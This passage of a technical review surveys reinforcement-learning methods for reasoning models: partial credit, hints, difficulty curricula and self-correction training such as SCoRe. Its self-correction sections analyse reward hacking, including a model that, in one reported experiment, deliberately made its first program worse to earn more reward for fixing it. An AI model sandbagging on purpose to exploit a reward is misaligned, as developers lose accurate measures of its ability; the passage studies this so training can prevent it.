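With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under partial credit, but the lead disappeared. At 16 attempts, partial credit was slightly worse every time, although a two-point difference is only about eight problems. Partial credit didn't help the model solve different training problems either. The two GRPO runs of the DeepSeek model had the same result on 97% of them, with 2,650 solved in both and 774 in neither.

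Partial credit gave the model many different scores to learn from, but the scores often favored the wrong programs. In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the enormous products made it run out of time. Another attempt was closer to a workable method but contained a logical error and scored lower. GRPO therefore reinforced the first approach, which could not solve the problem, and discouraged the second, even though it needed only a repair.

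To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed at least one test, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with a correct one. For 318 of the problems, the group contained both nearly correct programs and programs with a fundamentally unsuitable approach. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. This share stayed between 29% and 37% when they reworded the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

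They also measured how one small update from such a group changed the model's probability of writing a known correct solution. The probability barely rose, because the partial scores had mostly cancelled each other out. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the update clearly raised the probability.

This agrees with the Manufactoria result, where training with partial credit alone also made progress at first and then stalled. The two studies differ on the effect of switching from partial credit to pass/fail scoring. Li and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with partial credit for the first 256 updates and pass/fail scoring for the rest. The model reached 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, practically the same as with pass/fail scoring throughout.

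The training problems probably account for most of this difference. Pass/fail scoring was already producing rewards on the ordinary problems, and the models ended up solving about three-quarters of the training set, so a better start could help much less than it did on the HAS puzzles, where there was no reward at all. The HAS puzzles can also all be solved by the same method, so one correct program can help with the other 741. Two hard contest problems may need quite different algorithms, and each problem got only about 220 attempts in the whole run. A fairer test of the switch in ordinary programming would use groups of related problems from the 774 that neither run solved.

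### Worked solutions from a teacher

Most mathematics problems have no test cases to give partial credit for. In the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, SFT on a teacher model's worked solutions supplied the missing successes before GRPO. Each of the three rounds was planned to use ten Frontier problems and ten Beyond problems, but the actual number per round ranged from 20 to 43. In total, each model saw between 60 and 103 worked solutions. The teacher was instructed to check its work halfway through, consider another approach, and confirm at the end that the argument held together.

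Cai and colleagues chose the training set for GRPO based on how many problems were in each difficulty band. If most were too hard for the model, they kept easier ones in the set so that enough groups would contain both right and wrong answers. After each round, they sorted the problems again with the updated model.

The average lead over plain RL, about ten points in pass@256, reflects changes on individual problems. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model couldn't solve a test problem in 256 attempts. Training made the problem solvable in 226 of those cases, but 38 problems that a base model had solved became unsolvable.

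The results behind the average vary widely. Plain RL did better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain RL lowered pass@256 on the MATH500 test from 73.6% to 55.4%, so part of the curriculum's lead there comes from that drop.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 17%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 47%. The two newer models tend to write very long answers, which may have run into a length limit. If so, part of their improvement could come from learning to finish their answers within that limit, as in the physics results for ProRL.

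The experiment doesn't show how much of the new ability comes from the teacher and how much from the reward. Separating them would take two more runs, one with SFT on the worked solutions but no RL, and one with the same choice of problems but no teacher. Cai and colleagues report neither, and they don't name the teacher model. A hundred worked solutions are too few to cover the mathematics in the tests, so the models more probably picked up general habits, such as checking halfway or setting out answers more clearly. RL could then have made these habits more common, but the experiment can't confirm this.

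### Hints that disappear after training

A hint changes what the model tries while leaving the reward as it was. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out how much this can help. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q without a hint and h with one. If the model makes a attempts without the hint and, when these all fail, b attempts with it, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^a × (1 − h)^b

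Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.001 without the hint and h = 0.1 with it. Sixteen attempts without the hint have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success. If eight of the sixteen use the hint, the chance rises to about 57%.

Success with a hint is useful only if the model can later succeed without the hint. Qu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer, so few of the failures should be due to answers being cut short. For each problem, they took the opening of a human-written solution, usually the shortest piece that let the model succeed at least once. They then ran RL on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings.

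Training reinforced only what the model wrote after reading the opening, not the human text. Even so, the model improved on the same problems without the hint, and solved about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. On recent competition problems, pass@1 rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to as much as 83%.

Qu and colleagues noticed that the model often went back over the steps in the hint before continuing, so it practised from points that it might also reach unaided. This may explain why practice from the middle of a solution helps the model start from the beginning. To check this, they told the model in another run to continue without repeating or mentioning anything from the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them.

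The same human solutions were much less useful as examples for SFT. After several passes over them, the model memorised the solutions and its answers became too uniform for RL to improve. With less training, it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. The human solutions supplied something the model lacked, but it gained more from being rewarded for its own continuations of them than from being trained to copy them.

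Developers of large models use hints too. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial sketches of the reasoning to problems on which every attempt would otherwise fail. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints. This model is given a failed attempt and a reference solution, and it is rewarded more for hints that lead to some successes and whose benefit carries over to the problem without the hint. The second condition matters because the easiest way to produce a success is to give the answer away.

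Hints can come from a copy of the model itself instead of a person or a stronger model. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used RL to train one copy to break a problem into simpler questions, rewarding it if a model given those questions reached the right answer at least once in several tries. The other copy learned to solve the problems. When it did badly on one, it tried again with the simpler questions in the prompt, and the researchers then used SFT to train it to write the successful answers without those questions.

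Just adding such questions to the prompt raised pass@k, which suggests that the model knew the steps but had trouble connecting them. Detailed questions improved single-attempt accuracy more than vaguer ones, which had a larger effect on pass@k. The training used no outside information except the correct answers, which ordinary RL with verifiable rewards also needs.

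## Small models with known pretraining: how hard the training problems should be

Researchers who run RL on a downloaded model rarely know what was in its pretraining data. If the model then solves a seemingly new kind of problem, it may have learned the skill during RL, or it may have already seen thousands of similar problems in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models from scratch on problems they had generated, so they could control how far the RL problems went beyond anything the models had seen.

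The models have 100 million parameters, and their pretraining data consists of 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. A program generates each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then words it as a problem about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. A problem's difficulty is its number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations, and problems with 8 to 10 made up half of the data.

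One problem asks how many high schools there are in Evervale City. Westhaven City has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, or 8 schools in total. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, or 16. Evervale has 22 schools in total, including two more elementary schools than high schools. If it has x high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

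The worked solutions define one quantity per step, so a program can check them. For each quantity in the reference solution, the program checks that the model calculated it from the right quantities and got the right value. It ignores extra steps. An attempt counts as correct only if all the required steps and the final answer are right, so lucky guesses can't inflate pass@128 as they might in ordinary mathematics tests.

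### RL on four ranges of difficulty

Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all problems with 2–10 operations, some with 11–14 and almost none with 15–20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, with about 200,000 samples in each run. (Their appendix gives the first range as 8–10.)

| Operations in the RL problems | Compared with pretraining | Reward during RL |
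|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Familiar | Levels off |
| 9–12 | Partly new | Rises clearly |
| 11–14 | Slightly harder | Rises clearly |
| 17–20 | Much harder | Levels off |

On familiar test problems, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, RL could raise pass@128 too. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised it both at that length and at 15–20 operations, which was longer than anything in pretraining or RL. With well-chosen training problems, the gain in pass@128 reached 42 percentage points.

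Training on problems with 11–14 operations even made correct solutions to the hardest problems, those with 15–20 operations, more probable than training on problems with 17–20 operations did. This is probably because most groups of attempts at the longest problems were zero-advantage groups. Training on problems with 7–10 operations offered little gain beyond sharpening.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training at the edge of competence, on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts. As the model improves, problems that were out of reach move into this range, so the developer should re-sort the problems from time to time.

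### How far this settles the dispute

Zhang and colleagues argue that studies disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities because they tested different problems. Yue and colleagues, who found that base models catch up with RL-trained models at large k, used mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. The studies that found new abilities mostly used invented tasks. Zhang and colleagues reproduce both results in small models, where the same RL run can improve only pass@1 on familiar problems while raising pass@128 on harder ones. This is good evidence that the two findings are compatible.

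It explains the sceptical results less fully. The small base model's pass@128 on familiar problems was already close to 100%, so it could hardly rise. But in the Omni-MATH experiment of Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@256 on the test problems was only 69%, and RL lowered it. Perhaps the remaining problems were too far beyond the model, but nobody can check this by counting the operations in an olympiad problem. A harder olympiad problem may also need a different idea, whereas a word problem with 14 operations needs the same kinds of step as one with 10.

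There is also evidence from ordinary mathematics that occasional success is not enough. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at training problems that a model initially solved in less than 10% of attempts. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. These are the shares of hard problems that fell into each group in all three of their training runs:

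| Model | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% |

On many of the other hard problems, the models never earned a reward in at least one run. They failed to learn roughly half of the problems on which they did earn rewards.

Chen and colleagues took extra samples and reused earlier correct answers so that every group of eight contained exactly one success, but the model still did far worse on the unlearnable problems than on the others. Its correct answers to the unlearnable problems often came from bad reasoning. When asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, for example, it mistook the region for a flat square with an area of 256, divided by 8 for no good reason, and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding that answer teaches nothing useful about volumes. If each success comes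 from a different accident, RL has no common skill to strengthen.

They also had GPT-5 break the unlearnable problems into smaller ones. The model learned the smaller problems easily but made little progress on the originals. So pass@k can identify problems that might be at the edge of competence, but a developer would have to look at the reasoning to know whether the successes are worth reinforcing.

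### How much pretraining a new setting needs

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could transfer a skill from one setting to another. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only 2 operations. These short school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

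RL taught the model to solve the longer school problems with 1%, but not with 0% or 0.1%. With 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had learned long calculations from the zoo problems, but it needed some basic knowledge of the school setting before RL could teach it to use them there.

The threshold of about 1% is specific to this experiment. The total amount of pretraining was fixed, so we can't tell whether the share or the number of school problems matters. Even 0.1% of 10 billion tokens is 10 million tokens, far more than a handful of examples. The kind of example matters too. In another run, school problems again made up 0.1% of the pretraining data but included all lengths, and RL improved the model on school problems even when RL used only zoo problems.

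When short school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model also needed to practice school problems during RL. There was little transfer if school problems made up 1% or less of the RL data. At 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares brought little further improvement. RL on school problems alone did not make the model worse at zoo problems.

A small gain from RL can mean that pretraining had already taught the skill well. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining, then ran RL on problems with 11–14 operations in every case. More hard problems in pretraining improved the final model but reduced the gain from RL. The relative gain was largest when 20% of the pretraining data was hard, with RL adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations.

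### Mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower set of texts. Zhang and colleagues compared it with RL at equal compute. Both stages used mostly problems with 11–14 operations, plus some easier ones so the model wouldn't forget how to solve them.

RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write its own attempts. By the paper's estimate, each token of an attempt takes 5/3 as much compute as a token of mid-training. With six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, one RL problem takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

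The best way to divide the budget depended on the test problems. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while the reverse split gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15–20. On these hardest problems, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points. But with the larger budgets tested, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems.

The two stages use the same amount of compute but give the model different information. Mid-training provides complete worked solutions to problems at the edge of the model's competence, while RL only indicates whether the model's own answers are right. Mid-training may therefore help for the same reason that a teacher's solutions do. For many real problems, a developer would first have to obtain such solutions.

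Mid-training might also make more problems learnable. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with two versions mid-trained on 20 billion tokens. For each hard problem, they calculated how training on correct answers would change the model's parameters and compared this with the changes from other problems. The changes were more similar in the mid-trained models, which suggests that practice on one problem would help more with another. They did not run RL on these models to see whether previously unlearnable problems became learnable.

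### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

The program that checks the steps can also provide a process reward. Zhang and colleagues trained on 11–14 operations with the reward

R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of steps that are right

The best balance came at α = 0.2, which gives the final answer a weight of 0.2 and the steps a weight of 0.8. Suppose one attempt gets nine of ten steps right but the final answer wrong, and another gets the final answer right but only half its steps. The first earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. An outcome reward would give them 0 and 1, so the process reward reverses the order and ranks the attempt with sounder reasoning higher.

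On problems with 15–20 operations, adding the process reward raised pass@1 by 4–5 points. The models also made fewer mistakes about which quantities depended on which. A stricter reward, given only when the answer and every step were right, improved results as well.

However, the test also required every step to be right, so these models practised exactly what it measured. Some of the gain may come from writing out all the expected steps rather than from solving problems the model would otherwise get wrong. The method also depends on knowing the correct steps in advance.

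### A theorem about simple examples

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that in a simplified setting a model needs easy problems to start learning. Their task has two separate chains of n points each. The model gets a shuffled list of the links and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one.

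The model could follow the links one at a time, or it could wander back and forth along the right chain until it reached the end by chance. Both methods can earn nearly full reward, so the theorem also addresses whether RL will find the efficient method when the reward does not specifically encourage it.

The proof uses a much simpler model than a real language model. It has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each token draws on the others, without the usual softmax function. Training changes only the attention weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that:

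- the model treats all points alike at the start;
- it is already somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, but has a real chance of jumping to the other chain;
- it writes only points and never the same one twice in a row;
- training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, without the noise of a limited number of attempts.

Call an example simple if it starts within s steps of the end, where s stays fixed as the chains get longer, and let c be the share of simple examples in the training data. If c is above zero, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, from any point, within a training time of order

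n² / (c × ε²)

A small share of simple examples is therefore enough, although halving the share doubles this bound on the time. The model also learns to solve longer problems than it trained on. The proof requires all the other examples to be far from the end, but the researchers' experiments also worked with examples in between.

The second half of the theorem covers training data without simple examples. If every example starts more than some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began until at least time ε² × e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. Doubling the chain length multiplies the time in the theorem's first half by four, but here it squares the factor e^(κn), which makes learning practically impossible for long chains.

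The argument depends on what happens when an attempt jumps to an unrelated point. After such a jump, the attempt is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the chance of at least one jump and S is the chance of finishing correctly without one, then

average reward = (1 − h) × S + h / 2

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model jumps 10% of the time and otherwise steps forward. Starting 3 steps from the end, it avoids jumping in 0.9³, or 73%, of attempts, and its average reward is about 0.86. Reducing the jump rate to 9% raises the average reward by 0.012. Starting 100 steps from the end, the model almost always jumps at some point, and the same reduction raises the average reward by less than 0.00003. The incentive to step forward rather than jump is therefore more than 400 times as strong on the short problem.

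The model earns a reward in about half of its attempts at the long problems, but those rewards are almost unrelated to how well it followed the chain, so the reward gap is close to zero. On short problems, avoiding jumps clearly increases the model's reward. Stepping backward indirectly lowers the reward, because a longer route gives the model more chances to jump. RL therefore favours the direct route even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Because the model treats all points alike, when it learns to step forward near the end, it learns to do so everywhere.

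Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on ordinary language models. The problems were shuffled lists of equations whose variables are all 0 or 1, and the hardest ones required a chain of 14 dependencies. They also ran a version of the test on the 100-million-parameter model and word problems of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems, with 20 operations in the case of the word problems:

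| Model | RL on the hardest problems only | RL on a mixture including the hardest | RL on a mixture without the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 100-million-parameter model, pass@128 | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

Guessing would get half of the equation problems right, so training only on the hardest ones taught the first two models almost nothing. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on three levels of difficulty that included easier problems, but it still scored 52.9% when all three levels were hard, so the benefit didn't come just from variety.

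### Easy problems that still need the skill

The easy problems used in training should still require some of the skill being taught. In the chain task, the model can choose the wrong step even from a point next to the end, so an easy problem still gives it practice. A problem with a single string function gives it no practice in combining functions, which may explain why RL on single functions did little for combinations. Ran-Milo and colleagues also report that RL on very simple examples alone did not prepare language models for the hardest problems, so in practice training needs harder problems too.

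Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a formula that covers both cases. Their simplified model can already carry out every single operation and has to learn which operation in the prompt comes next. Let Δ be the chance of choosing the right next step, minus a small correction for guessing. For a problem with L steps, the push towards better choices is proportional to

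Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is roughly the chance of getting the whole chain right, and the second is how much there is left to learn. With only one operation in the prompt, there is nothing to choose between, so Δ is practically 1 and the push is practically zero. This is the failure of single-step training. For longer problems, the formula gives:

| Δ | Push from 2 steps | Push from 20 steps |
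|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0082 |

At first, only the two-step problem teaches the model anything. By the time Δ reaches 0.9, the longer problem also gives a useful training signal. In the full theory, longer problems have more operations to choose from, which makes their Δ lower at the same stage of training, so they start even further from being useful for training.

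If the next problems are too long, the model stops learning from the easy ones before it starts learning from the hard ones. At Δ = 0.99, for example, a problem with 1,000 steps would still give a push of only about 0.0000004. Huang and colleagues prove that large gaps in difficulty cause long periods without progress, followed by sudden improvement, while smaller gaps let the model move steadily from one length to the next. Nobody has to schedule the problems from easy to hard, because a model trained on the mixture learns them in that order anyway.

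They found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 updates, but when it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. When the training data included closely spaced lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one. When the lengths were far apart, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the longest multiplications stayed at zero.

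This also helps explain why easier problems are not always useful. Multiplying four-digit numbers requires much of the same procedure as multiplying five-digit ones, but the star puzzles with only two branches did not require the search that larger stars need. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the problems in their theory differ only in length. A harder problem may also need a rare piece of knowledge or a search for the right plan, and shorter problems won't help with that unless some of them need it too.

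## Correcting one's own mistakes: why rewarding both attempts was not enough

Even when a model makes mistakes on its training problems, it may be able to earn full reward without learning to correct them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2024). Their model answers a question, reads an instruction to correct any error in its solution, and answers again. The instruction is always the same, so the model has to judge for itself whether its first answer was right.

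In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). In its first attempt, the model multiplies 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, and gets 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

That answer came from a model trained with their method. Before training, a second attempt usually lowered accuracy. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 52.6% of the time on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

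### Training on examples of corrections

Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on examples built from the model's own answers. These are the results on MATH:

| SFT examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
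| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the successful corrections, the first answer was always wrong, so the model got no practice at leaving a right answer alone. Examples with two right answers reduced the damage, but they also made the model less likely to change any answer. In the last row, the second attempt did not change the outcome on any problem.

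The examples also contained the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. As SFT on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting the base model's first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

### Full reward without any correction

RL avoids the outdated examples because the model trains on its current mistakes. But it can also reward a model that never corrects its answers. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and suppose training maximises r₁ + r₂. A model that answers correctly and then repeats its answer gets 2, while a model that makes a mistake and corrects it gets only 1. If the model can learn to get every training problem right at the first attempt, it can get the maximum reward by repeating its first answers.

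Rewarding only the second answer still lets the model learn to copy its first answer, because copying a right answer gets the same reward as correcting a wrong one. On new problems, some first answers will be wrong, and a model that copies them will repeat the mistakes.

The reward also favored copying over revising from the start of training, because copying every first answer would have raised the base model's second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6%.

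When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary RL on the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, presumably because the same parameters produce both, but the gain from the first attempt to the second did not increase. The model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged much of the time.

### Two training stages and a bonus

Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and adds a penalty that grows as the model's first answers drift from the base model's. This largely prevents the model from earning reward by improving its first answer and then copying it. If first-attempt accuracy stays near 52.6%, copying can raise second-attempt accuracy only to about that level, and any further reward has to come from corrections.

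The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The four possible sequences then earn:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Sum | Sum for any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 | 1 − α |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 | 1 + α |
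| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the reward for the second answer by 11. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes its second, so a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. Without the bonus, it would earn 1 more. The bonus therefore makes the second attempt matter more than the first, and more than the penalties for drifting from the base model. Although the researchers describe it as a reward for progress, it does not specifically favour changing an answer.

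### Would a deliberate mistake pay?

A model could cheat by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. As the table shows, this earns 11, while being right both times earns 2. With α = 1 the two would earn the same, and with any larger α the deliberate mistake earns more. If the model keeps 98% of its right answers on the second attempt, being right first earns 1.78 on average, so deliberate mistakes earn more if the model can correct more than about 16% of them.

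This applies only if the reward for the second answer also counts towards the first. RL controls this with a discount factor, γ, which sets how much of a later reward goes to an earlier choice. The first answer is then credited with

r₁ + γ × [r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)]

If the second answer is right, a right first answer gets 1 + γ and a wrong one gets γ × (1 + α), so the wrong one gets more when γ × α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0, so each answer is credited only with its own reward, and a wrong first answer always gets 0. With α = 10, any γ above 0.1 would have given the model a reason to get its first answer wrong on purpose.

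They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1. Two right answers then receive a reward of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for a wrong answer followed by a right one. The model again ended up leaving its first answers unchanged.

The results on MATH show no sign of deliberate mistakes. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it was also 60.0% in a run without the bonus. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems.

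### Where the 15.6 points come from

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. They measure self-correction as second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy, which rose from −11.2 points to +4.4. Second-attempt accuracy itself rose by 23 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%.

Most of the 15.6-point improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model also had fewer wrong answers to correct, so its success rate on them rose somewhat more, from about one in ten to one in seven.

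They then removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| RL on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SFT on successful attempts in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Both the first stage and the bonus seem to help, although the 1.8 points that the bonus adds amount to only nine problems out of 500. A model trained with ordinary RL on single attempts reached 61.8% without a second attempt, so SCoRe's whole procedure added only 2.6 points.

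The second attempt was still a good use of computing time. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer among 32 separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then taking the most common answer raised it by 10.5 points.

The programming results are better evidence that the model had learned to correct mistakes. After training with SCoRe on one set of Python problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 15.2% of the problems, compared with 7.9% before training. A model trained by SFT on paired answers repaired a fixed set of faulty programs nearly as well as the SCoRe model, but when it revised its own programs, its second attempts were worse than its first.

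### Errors inside a single chain of reasoning

A reasoning model usually corrects itself before it gives an answer, and an outcome reward doesn't penalize mistakes corrected this way. In a Countdown puzzle, for example, the model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Suppose it first tries 25 + 30 ÷ 3 − 4, which makes 31. It earns 0 if it submits that, but 1 if it detects the error and goes on to find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

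Checking can raise the reward a lot on such puzzles. If each idea works 20% of the time, a model that stops after one idea earns 0.2 on average, while one that checks and tries up to five earns about 0.67. Checking would still help less if the first idea were better, as it does with two attempts, but Countdown solutions are hard to find on the first try and very easy to check.

That incentive was enough for one model but not for another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (March 2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before RL, Qwen checked its results and backtracked (dropped an approach that was failing) much more often than Llama.

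Gandhi and colleagues then used SFT to train Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included backtracking and often other habits. After this, RL raised Llama's score to Qwen's level or above. It worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama wasn't simply learning the right answers from a stronger model. Writing more was not enough either, because Llama stayed at 30–35% when meaningless placeholder text of the same length replaced the reasoning in the examples.

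Llama's obstacle was that it hardly ever tried to correct its own mistakes. After SFT taught it to do some checking and backtracking, RL made both more common. When the SFT examples covered four habits, RL reduced the other two, which were setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Those two lasted when the examples paired them only with backtracking, so whether a habit lasts depends partly on what else the model can do.

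The examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general texts. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical writing, chosen for these habits and rewritten as questions with worked answers. RL then brought Llama to about Qwen's level on Countdown. Pretraining on similar texts with few of the habits helped little. These experiments used small models and a single puzzle, and they measured accuracy rather than pass@k at large k.

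### Models that hardly ever change their answers

The same obstacle can stop SCoRe from working in small models. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*. The penalty on the first answer grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

The researchers suspected that the model revised too little. When its second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two answers are nearly the same, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. To check this, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make the model give second answers that differed from its first, and the first stage no longer collapsed.

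Their own method uses a single reward for both attempts:

R = r₂ − r₁ + w × r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of unit tests that the first and second programs pass. With w = 0, the model learned to make its first program worse to leave more room for improvement, which is the cheating that SCoRe's separate credit prevents. With w = 1, only the second program counts, and the model again failed to learn self-correction.

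Cho and colleagues chose w = 0.5, which leaves some incentive to get the first attempt wrong deliberately. If both programs pass every test, R is 0.5, but if the first fails them all and the second passes, R is 1. A deliberate mistake would therefore increase the expected reward if the model could repair it more than half the time. In practice the model repaired only about a fifth of its wrong programs, although deliberate mistakes would be easier to repair. Its accuracy on basic Python problems was 45.0% on the first attempt, about the same as after SFT alone, and 54.2% on the second.

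Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *PAG* that SCoRe had no advantage over plain RL on two attempts. They wrote their own version of SCoRe because Google DeepMind had not released the code. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 63.9% with SCoRe and 64.0% with plain RL, and Llama3-8B-Instruct reached 35.2% and 35.4%. In the Qwen model, the share of changed answers fell quickly under plain RL, and SCoRe only partly prevented the drop.

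In their alternative, the model first judges whether its answer is right, and answers again only if it judges the answer wrong. It earns a reward for each correct judgement, so it has a reason to check even when the first answer is right, and it can't earn that reward by copying. Accuracy rose to 65.2% and 36.7%, little more than a point above plain RL. Jiang and colleagues kept SCoRe's bonus and also credited each step only with its own reward, which they found essential for stable training.

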